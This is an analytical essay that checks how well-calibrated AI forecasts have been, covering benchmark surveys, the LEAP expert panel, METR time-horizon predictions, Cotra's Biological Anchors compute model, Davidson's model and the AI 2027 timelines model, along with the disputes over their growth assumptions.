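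The 906 ranges amount to far fewer than 906 independent tests, because all the ranges for a given question depend on the same outcome. If Cybench scores had stopped at 62%, most of the ranges that missed would probably have contained the outcome. It is safer to treat the survey as seven results, whose average coverage is 77% with a standard error of about four percentage points. That is compatible with both perfect calibration and coverage of about 70%.

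These forecasters may have done better than people in a laboratory for several reasons. Giving a range was optional, and only about a third of those who answered a question gave one, so they were probably more careful than average. They were forecasting only one year ahead. Most of the benchmarks also have a ceiling of 100%, which limits how far a forecast can miss on the high side. Revenue, which has no ceiling, had the lowest coverage. Epoch AI does not report how wide the ranges were, so some of the good coverage may come from ranges too wide to be useful. The OSWorld figure may also change a little, because Epoch AI raised the benchmark's final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

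Participants underestimated revenue partly because the question gave them a starting value that was too low. AI Digest put it at $4.7 billion, relying on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. Revenue grew 4.8 times. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, underestimated revenue at $17 billion even though she overestimated almost every benchmark, as she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

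The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right only because two errors offset each other. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high among forecasts made afterwards.

The forecasts also varied widely. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a strong human solution, some participants forecast less than 0.9 and others more than 1.82, which is above the theoretical maximum. This spread shows how much participants disagreed, and nobody gave it as an 80% range.

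Participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize

The most systematic current source of AI forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. The panel receives a new survey about once a month, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each.

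For most numerical questions, LEAP asks each person for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The 25th and 75th form a 50% range, which is easier to test than a 90% range because a calibrated forecaster should miss half the time. For instance, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030 and gave 9% as the 25th percentile. Most of these questions resolve in 2030 or later, so it is still unknown how often the outcomes will fall within the ranges.

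LEAP's charts also include bands showing the spread of the experts' medians, which Murphy and colleagues warn are not confidence intervals. They attribute 49% of the total variation in forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. If those are shares of the variance, the standard deviation of the medians is about 0.7 of the total standard deviation, so treating the spread of medians as the panel's whole uncertainty would give a range almost 30% too narrow. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal criticises how the organisers framed and reported a question on broad scenarios of progress, but that problem does not affect questions about a single measurable event.

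One such question has already produced a major surprise. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and only one had been solved since the prizes were announced in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

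On September 8, 2026, about a year after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

The panel's 10th percentile for the date was 2027, so the event came before the start of an 80% range. Even with a calibrated panel, events would come before the 10th percentile one time in ten. This single case therefore proves little about the panel, though it fits the pattern of the Olympiad and MATH forecasts.

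Some of the low probabilities may also reflect how people read the question. Many of the more sceptical respondents pointed out that the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If only an awarded prize counted, a solution in 2026 would be too late for the 2027 deadline. Others argued, wrongly, that such problems need new concepts that language models could not produce.

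The experts also disagreed much more than one would guess from the medians. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of the optimists cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and its partners were close to solving one of the problems. That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and a competitor published first.

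### Forecasts of time horizons in 2026

Many short-term AI forecasts now predict METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 60% range (20th to 80th percentile) of 15 to about 40 hours.

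By March Cotra considered this far too low. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in February, and Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) predicted that the figure would probably be over 100 hours at the end of the year. However, METR's 95% range for the model's horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few tasks long enough to measure such a horizon.

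In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new and harder tasks. That is close to the median of Cotra's January forecast and well inside its range. So far, the original forecast has been more accurate than Cotra's later revision. The comparison is imperfect, because METR changed the tasks and the revised guess was about tasks like the old ones.

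Manifold's play-money prediction market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* also did well. Its prices early in the year implied a median of about 20 hours and an 80% range of about 11 to 44 hours. A result of 27 hours would fall near the 70th percentile.

The measurements are too uncertain for a strict test. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, but for many tasks only a few people made an attempt or nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a wider range than Cotra's. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version, so forecasts of growth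 are easier to score than forecasts of a particular level.

LEAP's panel forecast a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left. The forecasts were for the longest horizon achieved, so the final figure cannot be lower than METR's result.

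In January, Cotra also picked five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of mastering in 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI systems had clearly mastered two of the first five, playing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably mastered a third. Of the harder five, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was arguably within reach. If her probabilities were well calibrated, AI should master about four tasks in the first group and one in the second by the end of December, and the results so far are on track for that. Cotra nevertheless judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% sooner than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

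### When the outcome depends on the measure

In November 2026, two analyses reached opposite conclusions about the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of research speed to calculate that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Eleven days later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with data on the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times those that OpenAI reported and 114 times those that Google reported. Extrapolations of METR's measurements were too high by factors of 33 and 41.

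Both could be right, because how much AI speeds up research is a different quantity from how long it can work alone on messy real tasks. But a forecaster who gave a range for "AI progress in 2026" would have been too low on one measure and too high on the other. Benchmark forecasts avoid this problem because forecasters name the test in advance. Their good coverage therefore may not carry over to forecasts of loosely defined outcomes, such as an AI that can replace engineers.

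Another test is under way with ordinary readers. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini published a quiz of about 30 questions, half of which ask for a 90% range. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) offered to remind participants of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030. A calibrated participant who gave about 15 ranges would miss five or more only 1.3% of the time if the questions were independent, so the quiz could reveal severe overprecision in one person once all its questions have resolved. It has not yet produced a coverage figure to compare with the others.

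### Coverage and direction in the record so far

| Forecast | Stated range or probability | Result | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, for June 2022 | Full distributions, 4 benchmarks | 2 far out in the tails | 3 too low, 1 too high |
| Hypermind, for June 2023 | Full distributions, 2 benchmarks | 1 far outside | Far too low on MMLU |
| Steinhardt, for June 2023 | Full distributions, 2 benchmarks | Both near the middle | 1 each way |
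| Metaculus tournament | Full distributions, 69 questions | Perhaps a quarter below the 10th percentile | Benchmarks too low, hardware and papers too high |
| Researchers surveyed in 2016 | 80% ranges, about 12 milestones | 1 outside by 2023 | Even |
| Researchers surveyed in 2022 | 80% ranges, 9 milestones | 8 outside | All too late |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Probabilities, 4 AI outcomes | 3 outside an implied 80% range | All too low |
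| 2022 tournament, domain experts | Probabilities, 4 AI outcomes | 1 outside an implied 80% range | All too low |
| AI Digest survey, for the end of 2025 | 80% ranges, 7 questions | 77% held | 5 medians too low, 2 too high |
| LEAP, Millennium Prize | 10% by 2027 | Happened in 2026 | Too late |
| Cotra, time horizon in 2026 | 60% range, 1 question | Inside, as of November | Slightly too low |
| Manifold, time horizon in 2026 | Implied 80% range, 1 question | Inside, as of November | Too low |

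The table covers more than a hundred questions, but these amount to perhaps half a dozen independent tests because many of the outcomes share a cause. Language models' sudden gains in mathematics and general knowledge in 2022 and 2023 account for the Hypermind misses, most of the misses in the 2022 survey, and much of what surprised forecasters in the existential-risk tournament. A second wave of progress, in models trained to reason at length, produced the Olympiad gold medal and probably contributed to the Navier–Stokes solution. Revenue in 2025 was a third surprise.

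Those few tests are stronger evidence of directional bias than of ranges that are too narrow. Forecasts of what AI could do were usually too low or too late, but in the one large set of explicit 80% ranges, close to 80% of outcomes fell inside the range. Apart from the 2016 survey and part of the Metaculus tournament, all the forecasts came due within about three years, so they offer little evidence on ranges that extend for decades.

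## Ranges in models of the compute that advanced AI needs

Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually called Biological Anchors, will not resolve for years, but one of its main inputs, the growth of effective compute, can already be checked. The forecast combines an estimate of this growth with an estimate of how much computation a transformative model needs. Cotra gave the computation estimate a range of more than ten orders of magnitude but gave no range for growth. Effective compute has since grown much faster than Cotra assumed.

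### How Cotra built the requirement

Three of Cotra's six reference points, or anchors, concern a neural network somewhat more powerful than the human brain. The three factors that Cotra multiplied to get its training cost can be written as

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per sample × number of samples.

Cotra's estimate of training compute multiplies three quantities. The first is the model's computing speed, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times a central estimate of the brain's speed that drew on a review by Joseph Carlsmith. The second is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. In the middle of the medium-horizon range, this is about nine hours, or 3×10⁴ seconds, per sample. The third is the number of samples, which depends on how many adjustable parameters the network has. Cotra's medians imply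 roughly 10¹⁴ samples. For that horizon, the requirement is 10¹⁶ × 3×10⁴ × 10¹⁴ = 3×10³⁴ FLOP.

The genome anchor keeps the same speed and a long horizon, but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime anchor starts from a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra centred this anchor's distribution about three orders of magnitude higher, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

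The table combines Cotra's weights with the medians in Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Cumulative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3×10³⁴ | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 15% | 80% |
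| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | no estimate | 10% | 100% |

Each anchor is a distribution several orders of magnitude wide. Cotra trimmed the low ends, reasoning that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model. She ruled out everything below 10²³ and reduced the probability of values from there up to 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher values. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the others.

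The weights are judgments, and Cotra thought a reasonable person could choose different ones. Cotra put the chance that no anchor is enough at 10% but considered 25% defensible. Cotra also gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would be enough, but could see how someone might say one third. That person's median compute requirement would be well above 10³⁷, at least two orders of magnitude higher than Cotra's.

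Cotra published the combined distribution as a chart, but its percentiles can be approximated from the table. This approximation treats each anchor as normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, or five for the evolution anchor, which roughly matches the uncertainty Cotra intended. The 10th percentile of the compute requirement is about 10²⁹ FLOP, the median about 10³⁵ and the 90th percentile above 10⁴¹.

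### From a requirement to a date

If effective compute grows by the same factor *g* every year, the wait is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the orders gained each year:

years = (log₁₀ of the requirement − log₁₀ of today's largest training run) / log₁₀ *g*.

GPT-3, the largest language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is twelve orders of magnitude higher. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it rises by 0.556 orders of magnitude a year and reaches the requirement in 12/0.556 ≈ 22 years, in 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it rises by 1.03 orders a year and reaches the requirement in about 12 years, in 2032.

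Errors in the requirement change the forecast date less when growth is faster. One extra order of magnitude adds 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and just under one year at the faster one. If the requirement is anywhere between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹, the slower rate gives dates from 2029 to 2052, a range of 23 years, and the faster rate gives dates from 2025 to 2037, a range of 12 years.

The 3.6-fold rate gives a date ten years before Cotra's median of 2052 because Cotra did not expect growth to stay constant. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra expected a rapid increase up to 2025, after which the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and spending would double every two years. Together these rates give growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which would take 31 years to cover twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra also capped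 spending on one training run at 1% of the largest economy's output and expected prices to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.

According to Open Philanthropy, Cotra's growth assumptions imply that a requirement of 10³³ FLOP would be met in 2043, 10³⁶ in 2050 and 10³⁹ in 2062. The first thousandfold increase takes seven years and the second takes twelve, so the long tail of late dates comes partly from the assumed slowdown in growth and partly from the high anchors.

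The choice of fixed growth assumptions can matter as much as the anchors. Participants in the 2022 existential-risk tournament forecast several of the same inputs, including chip prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. Substituting their forecasts while keeping Cotra's very wide distribution for the compute requirement moves the median date from about 2050 to about 2090. The participants had badly underestimated spending. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022, already more than they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost.

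### What growth turned out to be

In 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's growth assumptions, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with data and projections from Epoch AI. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the updated figure was 10.7-fold.

| | Assumed yearly growth | Updated yearly growth |
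|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold (30%) | 3.0-fold (200%) |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The forecasts of spending and chip prices were quite accurate. Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs, which explains much of the shortfall in physical computation. But about three quarters of the total error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. The next table shows how long it takes to cover twelve orders of magnitude when each error is corrected separately.

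| Growth assumption | Yearly growth | Years for twelve orders |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Physical computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra had warned readers that the estimate of algorithmic progress was the weakest part of the work. It had received the least time of the forecast's four main components, and it rested mainly on one paper. In that paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than it had in 2012, which means that the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

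Cotra then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers cannot yet optimise directly for a transformative task as they can for a narrow benchmark, and such a task might need progress on several problems at once. Cotra acknowledged that other readers might adjust the figure in the opposite direction. Without any adjustment, algorithms would have improved 1.7-fold a year and total growth would have been 4.7-fold a year, so an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22. The adjustment explains about four of the ten years between the original calculation and the corrected one. Most of the rest comes from the AlexNet figure being too low for the most advanced AI.

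### How well anyone knows the rate of algorithmic progress

The updated figure of threefold a year is also uncertain. Researchers estimate it by measuring how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result, and the estimate depends heavily on which result they choose. Alexander notes that measured rates differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones.

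| Evidence | Time to halve the computation | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Six areas of computer science, slow end | 36 months | 1.3-fold |
| Six areas of computer science, fast end | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classifiers (2022) | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Epoch AI, language models | about 8 months | 3.0-fold |

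With physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year, covering twelve orders of magnitude would take 18 years at the slowest of these rates and 12 years at the fastest. A forecaster who knew the requirement and the growth of hardware exactly would still have that six-year range.

The spread is not a probability range, because the studies measured different things and the earliest mostly predates modern AI. Epoch AI's figure relies on few data points, combines different tests, and cannot fully separate better algorithms from better training data. It also measures progress on existing benchmarks. Cotra's reason for assuming slower progress on a transformative task might still be correct, since nobody has trained such a model and worked backwards. The true rate could also be higher, because efficiency on old benchmarks leaves out abilities that earlier systems lacked entirely.

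Cost also limits how far the total can be extrapolated. If companies keep multiplying their spending on training by about 2.5 each year, the data centres for a single developer's next model will cost hundreds of billions of dollars soon after 2030. If growth in the total fell from 10.7-fold to 3.6-fold a year in 2030, a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP would be met in 2033 instead of 2032, but a requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP would be met in 2044 instead of 2037. A slowdown would therefore have little effect on the median and much more on the late end of the range.

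### Davidson's ranges on growth

Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, partly treats growth as uncertain. It keeps Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, with small changes, but calculates growth from investment in chips, software research and training runs. In the model, AI that can already do part of this research speeds up the rest. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different values for each input.

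Each input had a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Davidson also made some inputs vary together. For example, if spending on software research grew fast in one run, spending on hardware research usually did too. Such links widen the range of results. The sum of three errors of the same size has a standard deviation 1.7 times that of a single error if they are independent, but 3 times if they always occur together.

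| | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 |
| Davidson, AI able to do all cognitive tasks | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Davidson, with a median requirement near 10³¹ FLOP | 2027 | 2033 | 2054 |

Davidson's median is nine years earlier than Cotra's, mainly because Davidson models how AI speeds up research and expects higher spending. Their 10th percentiles differ by less than two years. These gaps slightly understate the change because Davidson's milestone is harder to reach. Even so, putting ranges on the inputs did not add much probability to very early dates.

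One reason is that the model's draws could never fall outside the conservative and aggressive values. Another is that Davidson kept Cotra's slow central estimate for software, a doubling every 2.5 years. Davidson called this assumption conservative, noted that most measurements in specific areas showed a doubling every one to two years, and estimated that a faster rate would bring the dates forward by two to five years. In the same report, when discussing how quickly AI might improve after matching humans, Davidson wrote that software was already doubling roughly once a year. Davidson therefore had evidence of faster progress, but it had limited influence on the central estimate.

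### Cotra's forecast with a range on growth

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Biological Anchors before the new growth data existed. According to Alexander, Hobbhahn thought the forecast was overconfident because it used fixed numbers for the decline in computing prices and the efficiency of algorithms, and he thought it should have used distributions that change over time. Hobbhahn also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data than she did. Cotra agreed in an online discussion that a better model would put a wide range on algorithmic progress.

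A rough calculation shows how much difference this would have made. Let the logarithm of yearly growth be normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After *t* years, effective compute has a central value of 23 + μ*t* in orders of magnitude, and an uncertainty of σ*t* because an error in the growth rate accumulates every year. If anchor *i* has weight *w*ᵢ, median *m*ᵢ and standard deviation *s*ᵢ, the chance that compute has reached the requirement is

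Σ *w*ᵢ × Φ[(23 + μ*t* − *m*ᵢ) / √(*s*ᵢ² + σ²*t*²)],

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations.

According to Epoch AI's summary, training computation grew by a factor of ten billion between 2010 and 2022, or about sevenfold a year. Multiplied by AlexNet's 1.7-fold annual improvement in algorithms, that made effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. Cotra's assumptions for the period after 2025 implied growth of 2.5-fold a year. There were good reasons to expect a slowdown, and Epoch AI noted evidence that an earlier, steeper estimate of the trend no longer held. Even so, a forecaster who took both figures seriously would have needed a range for annual growth in which tenfold was unlikely but not extreme.

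The table uses the same standard deviations for the anchors as before. In the two middle rows, the 80% range for growth extends by a factor of two or three on either side of 3.6.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Chance by 2028 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3.6-fold | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| 80% range of 1.8 to 7.2-fold | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% range of 1.2 to 10.8-fold | 8% | 13% | 20% |
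| Exactly 10.7-fold | 20% | 36% | 54% |

The first row approximates Cotra's model reasonably well over this period. The row reaches 10% in about 2031, the same year as the published 10th percentile, and its 7% for 2030 is close to the 8% that Epoch AI reports. It would be a poor approximation for later decades because it leaves out the slowdown that Cotra expected.

Hobbhahn's criticism is correct but explains only part of the problem. In August 2026 Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, and Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model also gave 2030. Cotra's 80% range just excluded that year, but a range that allowed for uncertainty in growth would have just included it. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project considered dates before 2028 likely, and those would have fallen outside even the wider of the two ranges.

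Correcting the central estimate raises the chance by 2030 from 7% to 36%, while widening the range on growth raises it to only 13%. In this simplified calculation, the wider range also moves the median about two years later, because very slow growth delays the date by more than equally surprising fast growth advances it. Cotra's forecast had both a range that was too narrow and a central estimate that was too late, and the late central estimate was the more serious error.

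This comparison cannot test whether the outcome fell within the forecast range, because transformative AI has not arrived and the median of 2030 is another forecast, which could prove much too early. However, the error in the growth rate is documented, and Cotra's range did not allow for it.

### One wrong number or a wrong method

Alexander judges Cotra's model fairly favourably. He thinks Cotra was right that progress would come mainly from larger training runs, that it would be smooth enough to measure, and that spending would rise enormously. In his account, the predicted date was too late because of one badly estimated number and smaller errors in the same direction, and correcting the growth figures brings it close to current forecasts. He credits the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had argued that a complicated model could depend on one or two of its inputs, and had mentioned the algorithmic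 forecast as a reason for further doubt.

A formal sensitivity analysis could have shown this in advance. For small errors, the relative uncertainty of the wait is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared relative uncertainties of the gap and of yearly growth, both measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra's gap was about twelve orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of about four, or 35%. An 80% range of 1.8 to 7.2-fold yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.23 orders of magnitude around a mean of 0.56, or 42%. A factor of two either way in yearly growth therefore added slightly more uncertainty to the wait than the entire spread of the biological anchors, which took up most of Cotra's work.

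Alexander's account may rate the anchors too highly. In another 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model, raising growth in effective compute to about twelvefold a year moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Moving the date to 2028 also took a cut in the compute requirement, from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP. That cut was based on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. If the guess is right, Cotra's central estimate of the requirement was also several orders of magnitude too high.

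An early arrival date also would not be enough to tell which input was wrong. The simple formula gives arrival in 2030 for either 3.6-fold growth and a requirement near 4×10²⁸ FLOP, or 10.7-fold growth and a requirement near 2×10³³ FLOP. A forecaster who thinks low requirements are likely can get a median near 2030 without changing Cotra's growth rates. Measured growth now favours the second combination, but the requirement will remain unknown until someone trains such a model.

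The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether, in a dispute that Alexander had reviewed in an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky did not believe that the amount of computation used by the brain or by evolution was useful for estimating how much an AI would need. He also expected researchers to discover methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as no amount of spending on the technology of 1900 would have bought an aeroplane that engineers could build in 1920. If existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, he thought, people would probably find better ones first.

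Some people who replied to Alexander's retrospective sided with Yudkowsky. They objected particularly to the evolution anchor, in which tiny worms do almost all of the computation. Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the median. His critics answered that implausible estimates on both sides are a reason to distrust the process that produced them, even if the average looks sensible. A calculation with several uncertain factors works well when each is off by perhaps a factor of two, because five independent errors of that size typically combine to a factor of less than five. But if one factor has no real connection to the answer, multiplying or averaging cannot correct for it.

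The cancellation also applies only to the median. With a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the medium-horizon anchor alone has an 80% range of about 4×10³⁰ to 2×10³⁸ FLOP. Adding the other anchors widens the range at both ends, especially the upper end. Dismissing the evolution anchor as meaningless therefore means dismissing much of the late tail too.

People also disagree about whether the better methods Yudkowsky predicted have appeared. Alexander thinks they have not, and treats the most important development since 2024, letting models reason for longer before they answer, as a change within the existing approach. Those who replied counted it as an example of what Yudkowsky had predicted, because it improved abilities without a matching increase in training. Davidson had partly anticipated it in 2023, estimating that longer thinking could reduce the training run needed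 by one to three orders of magnitude or more, and that this would bring the best-guess date forward by about five years. The framework could therefore accommodate the change, but only after someone thought to add it.

Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, defended a more modest use of the method. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the specific criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting limits on plausible dates. Epoch AI similarly describes training one very large model as a brute-force route to advanced AI, whose date could serve as a "soft upper bound" on arrival by any route. An early arrival would not contradict such a bound, but it would count against the 10th percentile, which readers need to judge how soon to prepare.

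Cotra's 10% allowance for a failure of the framework also covered error in only one direction, the case in which every anchor was too low. Cotra made no comparable allowance for an unforeseen shortcut. Reserving 5% for a surprise that brought transformative AI before 2030 would have raised the chance of it by that date from 8% to about 13%, as much as the wider range on growth did.

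## Ranges in forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

Nobody can yet measure how often forecasters' ranges for the arrival of advanced AI contain the actual date, but readers can already test the ranges in other ways. They can change the model behind a range and see how far the dates move. They can also check whether forecasters revise their dates by more than their ranges imply, and whether the ranges of forecasters who disagree could all contain the actual date.

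### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came with a model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The simpler of its two methods extrapolates time horizons, in this case the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time:

1. Start from the horizon in early 2025, which the forecasters put at 15 minutes.
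2. Choose how long the horizon takes to double. The central value was 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.
3. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.
4. Calculate when the horizon gets there, add a few months for the system to become cheap, and shorten the wait because AI will speed up research along the way.

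Each forecaster gave about a 40% chance to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, and about the same to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes *T*₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take

*T*₀ × [1 − (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>] / α.

This never exceeds *T*₀/α, however large *n* becomes. With *T*₀ = 4.5 months and α = 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so it passes any threshold by about the end of 2028. The table shows the wait from early 2025 for several values of α, assuming 2,000 working hours per year and leaving out the adjustments in step 4.

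| Growth | Wait for a six-week horizon | Wait for a ten-year horizon | Horizon infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| Each doubling 5% shorter | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| Each doubling 15% shorter | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Under exponential growth, that difference delays the forecast arrival by more than two years, but if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the delay is less than eight months. How much the other inputs matter therefore depends on the choice of growth curve.

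The computational physicist titotal made this criticism in 2025. The original model had no error bars on the 10% figure, although it is one of the most influential inputs. It also had none on the starting horizon, although METR's own chart showed them. In one test that titotal cites, a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and its median was 2035. The model's early dates therefore came from the shape of its curve and hardly depended on what AI can do today.

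titotal also thought the reasons for choosing that curve were weak. Progress had sped up recently, but many curves grow faster than an exponential, and a speed-up alone doesn't favour this one. Another argument was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But if older models had waited longer for release, the true gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, so this made recent progress look faster than it was.

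Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and gave the 10% figure a distribution in a revised model in June 2025. He still disagreed with titotal about the general method. He had also never relied on the model alone. Lifland and colleagues report that the model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but that he had moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. By November he expected an AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. If it does, even the model's date will have been too late.

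Data from the first year were not enough to show which curve was right, because the curves differ by much less than the uncertainty in such a measurement. After 13 months, exponential growth gives an 80% horizon of about 1.9 hours, and the faster curve gives 2.4 hours. METR's result in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, which is above both.

### Error bars on the trend

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task, then finding where the curve crosses 50%. For the strongest models, that point falls among the longest tasks, where METR has the least data. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the original tasks and 2.3 times on a larger set. Even in the larger set, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks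 longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set, which is one reason METR later built harder tasks.

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen. METR originally put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about six months for 2024 and four and a half for the first part of 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months.

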